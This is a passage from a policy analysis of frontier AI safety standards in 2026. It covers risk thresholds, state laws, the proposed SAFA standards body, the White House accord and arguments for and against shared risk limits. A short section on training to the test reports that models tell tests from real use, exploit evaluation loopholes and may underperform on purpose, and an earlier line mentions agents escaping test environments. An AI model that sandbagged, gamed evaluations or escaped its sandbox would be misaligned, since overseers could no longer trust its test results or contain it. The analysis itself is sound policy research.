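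| Chemical and biological weapons | Little advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help |
| Loss of control | Less able than expert humans | Broadly as able as an expert | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects |
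| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

For biological weapons, Tier 1 uses a moving baseline and Tier 2 a fixed one, so the tiers can overlap. Suppose 2 in 100 novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, and 5 in 100 can complete it with either the public information of 2026 or a new model. The model has no advantage over public information, so it fits Tier 1. But if three percentage points is a meaningful improvement on 2021, it also fits Tier 2. The framework would be clearer if both tiers used the same baseline.

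OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for every risk in the table except manipulation, but gives no maximum probability. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. To make this judgment more conservative, it treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A regulator could use that record to check whether any of the conditions had since occurred. The record is therefore more useful than a bare statement that the risk is acceptable, but another developer could follow the same procedure and accept ten times as much risk.

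### Other states, and Washington's review

New York's legislature originally passed its RAISE Act with a higher figure than California's: at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

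If several large states use the same definition of catastrophe, developers will have a common S across much of the United States without Congress acting. They would still have no common p. A state could adopt one later, but it would need a way to check the estimates, as the FAA has for aircraft and the NRC has for reactors.

The federal government may also challenge some state rules. A presidential order in the Federal Register (2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, as well as laws to refer to a task force. The order specifically mentions laws that may make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, so a successful challenge on those grounds would weaken it more than it would weaken a law that set a risk limit.

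### The Frontier Model Forum and SAFA

The Frontier Model Forum has done the most to compare developers' practices. But its members do not have to follow its reports, and it has left the choice of baseline open. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped found it, now want a body with more power to test models and set standards.

The idea for a shared standards body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei's essay of 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15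 September.

The planned standards body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

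SAFA would start without government backing, since the companies plan to create it "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, but a developer that left SAFA could apparently keep selling its models. The nuclear operators' institute also began as an industry initiative, but it had the NRC's backing.

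The companies had originally wanted to work with the government. According to 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed more regulation, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

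According to 李, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify auditors
- write the criteria that decide which models need evaluation

The last of these could become a common capability threshold, though reaching it would trigger an evaluation and not necessarily a safeguard. Its baseline would depend on how SAFA defines a frontier model. If SAFA defined frontier models as those within a certain distance of the best one, the threshold would rise as the best model improved. If it defined them by a specific dangerous ability, the threshold would stay fixed and cover more models each year.

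SAFA does not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in its first round, though it might add them later if their models become capable enough. These developers' models would still raise any post-AI baseline that SAFA's members used. SAFA could prevent this by choosing a pre-AI baseline, but the reported plans do not mention one.

The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some people involved doubt that it has enough money and expertise, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Elon Musk has suggested instead that rival developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

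As of late September, the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were considering candidates to lead it, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, a former Biden official. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a possible scientific adviser. The membership rules were not settled, and any agreement on standards would have to comply with antitrust law. Cohere's chief executive had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

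### Six companies and four layers of control

The White House accord has broader support than SAFA but is less demanding. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any European or Chinese developer.

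The accord describes four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
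| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from those running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

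For now, a company can ignore the accord without a legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but no federal agency supervises compliance, according to Mondaq. The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, or whether anyone must publish the results. It doesn't appoint a common auditor either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

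If a developer wrote the accord's four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, failing to follow them could violate state law, and California could then enforce that part of the accord. The accord does not require any company to do this, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

The auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and each company decides what it intends. Suppose one company wants its filter to block 90% of dangerous requests and another wants to block 99%. An auditor sends each filter 1,000 such requests. The first blocks 910 and meets its target, while the second blocks 980 and misses its target. The auditor would be correct to report that only the first filter works as intended, even though it let through 90 dangerous requests and the second let through only 20.

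The accord therefore compares a company's controls with the company's own plans and implies no particular baseline for risk. An audit of this kind can still reveal a broken safeguard, which matters after a year in which AI agents repeatedly escaped from test environments, but it cannot show that a working one is strong enough.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists them.

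| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | The companies announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | The companies have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company aims to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance |

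Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines do make failure easier to see, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has had time to finish an assessment, and the milestones include no date for a first audit report.

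Companies could meet the same minimum standards for controls and still have different risk thresholds. The standards might require every company to record what its AI agents do, investigate alarms within an hour and test each model before release. Suppose two companies meet all of these requirements, and each finds that its new model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 5 in 10,000. A company with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would hold its model back, while one with a threshold of 10 in 10,000 would release it. The word "internal" also leaves it unclear whether the companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

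The task force and the companies made one judgment about risk at the meeting, repeating the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Their statement did not define the likelihood or scale of harm that would count as such a threat.

The task force could still recommend something more specific. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report would be due on 1 February, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines.

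### Government testing and general principles

The US government can also look at some models before release, under a voluntary system that Trump ordered in June 2026 in response to concern about cyberattacks. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the order places no formal requirements on developers. Government testers could give every developer's model the same test, which would make the results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide what result should stop a release.

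General AI standards do not settle that either. OpenAI's framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO 42001 specifies a management process, much as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. In China, the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI goes further, combining fixed red lines with scrutiny that depends on the closed frontier, but it is a voluntary proposal.

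Britain has tried to build wider agreement on principles. On 4 December, King Charles presented ten Dumfries House Principles for AI, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. One principle is that developers and those who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This principle addresses who should be responsible for a harm, but sets no limit on how likely the harm may be.

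The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) explains that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. The British government separately plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to gather countries that want to regulate AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intended to outline the plan at a G20 meeting in Florida later in December.

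### What is settled so far

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Common" means several developers share a rule or definition, and "only disclosed" means each developer makes its own choice and explains it.

| Status | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Harms to assess | The EU code's signatories assess the same four risks |
| Common | Size of a catastrophe | California's law counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
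| Common | Written frameworks | California requires large developers to publish one, and signatories of the EU code's safety chapter must write one |
| Common, but voluntary | Layers of control | Six American companies have promised the same four |
| Only disclosed | Capability thresholds | Each developer defines its own tiers or thresholds |
| Only disclosed | Acceptance of remaining risk | Each developer sets its own criteria and gives its reasons |
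| Not settled | Highest acceptable likelihood of a catastrophe | Neither the laws nor the accord give a number |
| Not settled | Baseline | California excludes AI models as sources of public information, the EU code allows some comparisons with other models, and developers choose the rest |
| Not settled | Combined risk from all developers' models | Each developer assesses mainly its own models |
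| Not settled | Auditors under the accord | The accord has no rules on their qualifications, methods or publication of results |
| Not settled | SAFA's powers | In late September, the companies had not decided who would belong or whether it would test models itself |

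## What a shared standard could fix, and the objections

Developers could agree on a baseline without agreeing on a limit, or on a test without agreeing what score is too high. An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to another, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Five things developers could agree on

The least demanding agreement would set a common date, such as 2023, from which every developer measures added risk. Developers would then need estimates of how likely each harm was in that year. If each developer made its own, their results would still not be comparable, so an independent team would have to produce a single shared set.

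Developers could all use the same baseline date and still behave as they did before. Suppose two developers agree that a risk was 10 in 10,000 in 2023 and would rise to 14 in 10,000 if either released its new model. One has set itself a limit of 12 in 10,000 and holds its model back, while the other has a limit of 20 and releases its model.

With common tests, every developer would put its models through the same tasks and publish the scores, but decide for itself what score would require stronger safeguards. An outside tester such as CAISI or METR could run the tests, so that developers could not choose favourable conditions. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so the agreement has to fix the number of attempts as well as the task. It also has to specify whether several copies of a model may work together.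 *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a cybersecurity test. Even under identical conditions, a developer could set its threshold just above its newest model's score.

Common thresholds would prevent that, because every developer would have to respond at the same level of ability or risk. Someone must then rule on unclear cases, and it should not be the model's own developer. Developers would also need to respond in the same way. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a threshold as a tripwire that stops a release, while others treat it as a step that triggers more safeguards. Two companies could therefore cross the same threshold and only one would stop. A common threshold that applies to each release separately also would not limit the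 number of releases.

The NRC handles that problem by combining a limit on each change with a benchmark for a plant's total risk, and AI developers could do the same. Someone would have to estimate both the risk each new model adds and the combined risk from all developers' models, including open-weight ones. No developer can see enough of its rivals' work to do this, so the job would fall to a regulator or another body with access to all the models. That body's estimate could be badly wrong. Developers might also rush to release models before the combined risk reached the benchmark. A rule about releases would also miss models that a company uses only internally, which Ziosi and colleagues note are often its most advanced.

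The Frontier Model Forum has suggested a simpler approach. Each developer would commit to safety standards as strict as current practice, and share enough about its safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to know what that practice is. Developers would compare safeguards instead of estimating risk, and they could start without a regulator.

But the Forum does not define current practice. Suppose that five developers' filters block 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests, and that the developer at 60% has not signed. If current practice means the average, which is 88.4%, the standard would let the other four weaken their filters to that level. The average would then fall to 82.7%, and they could weaken their filters again. A rule that no developer may drop below its own past level would prevent this repeated weakening. Even then, a filter that lets through 1% of dangerous requests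 does more harm when the model behind it is more capable.

### The same twenty releases under each agreement

The earlier example had twenty releases, each adding 5% to a risk that started at 10 in 10,000. The agreements would treat that sequence very differently.

| Agreement | First release stopped | Highest risk reached, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Common date only | Depends on each developer's own limit | Up to 26.5 |
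| Common tests, separate thresholds | Depends on each developer's own threshold | Up to 26.5 |
| Common threshold: each release may add at most 5% | None | 26.5 |
| Common threshold: risk may rise at most 25% above the start | 5th | 12.2 |
| Each release may add at most 5%, and risk may at most double | 15th | 19.8 |
| As strict as current practice, with safeguards unchanged | None | 26.5 |

The 25% limit keeps the risk lowest here, but on its own it would let a single model add the whole 25%. The joint rule would stop any model that added more than 5%, which gives people time to notice a mistake before the next release. After fourteen releases under the joint rule, the risk is 19.8, so the fifteenth model could still go ahead if its developer added safeguards that cut the increase from 5% to 1%.

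Nobody can yet measure total risk precisely enough to apply that rule. Even if the starting figure were exact, a regulator would stop the eleventh release if later estimates were 20% too high, or the nineteenth if they were 20% too low. If an estimate might be only half the true figure, a regulator that wanted to be sure risk stayed below double the starting level would have to stop releases as soon as the estimate rose above that level, which could happen with the first release.

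Developers have made little progress towards such estimates. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk its developer would accept or set out a plan for quantifying it. Ziosi and colleagues raise the problem of how to add up different kinds of harm, which better data would not solve. There is no agreed unit for comparing the risk of a ruinous cyberattack with the risk of a pandemic, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are low. For now, a cap on total risk could prompt an investigation into one kind of harm, but it could not decide releases automatically.

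### The case for agreeing

A shared standard would let outsiders compare developers' claims. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five frameworks with international risk management standards. Even within one company, they could not tell whether the thresholds for different dangers represented similar levels of risk. A bank choosing between two models therefore learns little from hearing that both stayed within their developers' own thresholds.

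Developers would also gain less from being careless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify a release by comparing its added risk with competitors'. Google had earlier made a good case for acting together when it said, in a passage quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, that the "social value" of some safeguards is much lower if the field does not adopt them broadly. If every developer had to meet the same limit, a developer that spent heavily on monitoring would not lose customers to one that spent nothing. This works only if the limit is enforced, because each developer would gain from being the only one to ignore it.

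The public could also have a say in how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where to set that level, whether the model had passed it and what to do next. Newman and colleagues call this "chilling" and want government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee thresholds.

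Using the same tests would be enough to make developers' claims comparable. Developers would also have to use the same risk limit to reduce the advantage of being careless, or to give the public a say in that limit.

### Whether the science is ready

A standard set too early could lock in a bad test. One built on SecureBio's virology questions would have been out of date by the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Formal standards also change slowly. According to the 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and electronic technology, may take between three and twelve. A developer that releases four models a year would release twenty between ISO reviews.

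The later review of open problems adds that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that numerical scores can seem more precise than they are. Anthropic raised a related worry about its own policy when it gave up fixed lists of controls for future models.

Collman and colleagues wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but speak only for themselves. They draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, and think a developer should put a number on its uncertainty even if the number is a guess, then update it as understanding improves. They cite NASA as an organisation that often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Regulators have used aviation's limit of one in a billion for decades, though it rests partly on an arbitrary number.

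Their argument is convincing for a baseline date or a tolerable level of risk, since neither depends on how good today's tests are. It is much weaker for the tests, which a standards body should expect to replace often. A standard could put the date and the risk level in its main text and the tests in an annex that experts revise every few months. Developers would then have a fixed target while the tests improved.

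### Rules written by the largest companies

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September 2026 that AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked for an antitrust waiver. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver to let developers write safety standards together would strengthen the largest ones.

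This could happen without anyone intending it. If complying with a standard costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. It could also happen on purpose. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a competitor's model clears it.

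In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez draws a warning from the history of bond ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable ratings, so it approved three firms to provide them, but it never published criteria by which other firms could qualify. By Gomez's account, there were still only three approved firms 25 years later. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the firms went on to give their top grade to securities based on risky mortgages. The White House accord could allow the same mistake, because each developer hires its own auditor and the accord has no rules about who qualifies.

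Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises and its framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. His example is still a good one. But he accepts that AI needs "guardrails" and says the dispute is over who writes them, so his argument supports published criteria and independent rule-makers more than it supports having no standard. Ferguson was objecting to companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His objection has less force against a limit that a government agency sets after hearing from both small and large developers.

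A standard can also exempt most newcomers by applying only to models above a certain level of ability. A new company whose model reached that level would have to bear the cost of complying, but its model could be as dangerous as an established company's.

### Settling at the weakest member's level

If every developer has to consent, the one that tolerates the most risk can decide the result. Suppose five developers would accept yearly risk increases of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 in 10,000. The last will refuse any limit below 10, while the others can sign a limit of 10 and remain stricter in practice, so 10 is the limit they can all agree on. A careless company can already raise a moving baseline for everyone, and under consensus it could also loosen the rules.

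The White House accord looks like an example of this. Anthropic signed it seventeen days after Amodei asked for evaluators with employee-like access, but it doesn't specify how much access an outside auditor must have. The government also had a part in the accord, so the weakest company may not have been the only reason for the omission.

A low minimum still helps if it makes the least careful developer stricter and the others don't relax. Anterola, Ball and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for this reason, and any company could set a stricter one. The danger is that a strict developer relaxes because it can now say that it meets the industry standard. With majority voting, the five developers in the example would adopt a stricter limit, 3 instead of 10. But a company that lost the vote could leave a voluntary body, so majority voting needs the backing of a law or of customers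 who refuse to buy from non-members.

### Developers outside the agreement

A voluntary standard binds only the developers that adopt it. SAFA, for instance, would start without Meta and many open-weight developers.

Suppose members and outsiders take turns making the twenty releases, and only members observe a limit of 25%. The first four releases go ahead. Members then stop, but outsiders make eight more, and the risk ends at 18.0 in 10,000, above the limit of 12.5 but below the 26.5 that all twenty releases would have produced. The members' restraint would reduce the risk of accidents and loss of control more than the risk of misuse, because attackers could switch to an outsider's model.

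A partial agreement is therefore worth having for some harms, even if it cannot keep total risk below a cap. Governments can widen it by applying the standard to every company that sells in their markets, including foreign ones. Some companies outside the agreement may also accept limits voluntarily, as Z.AI's part in writing a framework with red lines suggests. But no standard can control models that people have already downloaded, so a later agreement would leave more risk uncontrolled.

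Gomez wants countries to confront the risks together. After talks with the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, he said leaders and AI executives had largely agreed that democratic countries need to coordinate on standards, according to Fortune (2026). Such coordination would cover most of the leading closed models, but not China's open-weight ones.

### Training to the test

Developers want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so they are tempted to train a model to do well on a published test without making it much safer. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the common threshold is 20%. Its developer trains it to refuse anything that resembles the published questions. The model now scores 10% on the official test, but an attacker who words the requests differently still succeeds 35% of the time.

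Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game thresholds or definitions to reduce their regulatory burden. Models may also distort test results. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to underperform deliberately. They add that a test can show only the least a model can do, because someone with better methods may later get more out of it.

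Testers can keep some questions secret and change them regularly. In the example, a tester with unpublished questions would measure 35%, and the 25-point gap between the two results would itself be a reason to investigate. Testers can also retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals, and repeat the tests after any material change, as Tse and colleagues recommend. These measures work well against a developer that has trained its model on the questions, but less well against a model that can tell whenever it is being tested.

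Separate tests do not avoid the problem, though, because a company that chooses its own tests after seeing what its model can do has even more freedom to obtain a reassuring result. A common test does add the danger that everyone will miss the same thing, so it makes sense for developers to keep running their own tests alongside the shared ones.

### Who may set the acceptable level

An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help an attacker, but that does not give them the right to accept the danger on behalf of other people. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, agrees, writing that the final decision about acceptable risk requires "inclusive public discourse", meaning input from a range of groups and institutions that can represent collective values.

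By that standard, SAFA would have no better claim than a single company. Newman and colleagues note that cross-industry initiatives are not necessarily independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They compare AI with food and medicine, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe. They also cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the highest of the measures, though some thought these thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them.

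Elected legislatures have a stronger claim to set a shared standard, since voters can remove their members. After the White House accord, former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan called on Congress to help regulate AI and said that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Cohere CEO Gomez also thinks solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. He praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump signed the accord, which relies on the companies to police themselves.

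A legislature can let a regulator set the limit, as with aviation's. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels of people from different affected groups to advise on AI thresholds. Such a panel could question experts and recommend a limit. The regulator would then adopt or reject it and publish its reasons. Developers would still do much of the measuring, because they know their models best, but they would not decide whether the result was good enough.

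If a government declines to set any limit, a limit that developers share is better than none. Hanley and Rao propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead. A limit agreed in such talks would have more legitimacy if it expired after a fixed period, so that a stopgap written by companies did not become permanent.

Governments with an equally good claim to set a threshold may also choose different ones. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage, while the threshold in California's law is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Each government can decide for its own residents, but a pandemic that began with help from a Californian model could kill people in countries whose governments had no part in setting California's threshold and might never have accepted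 it.
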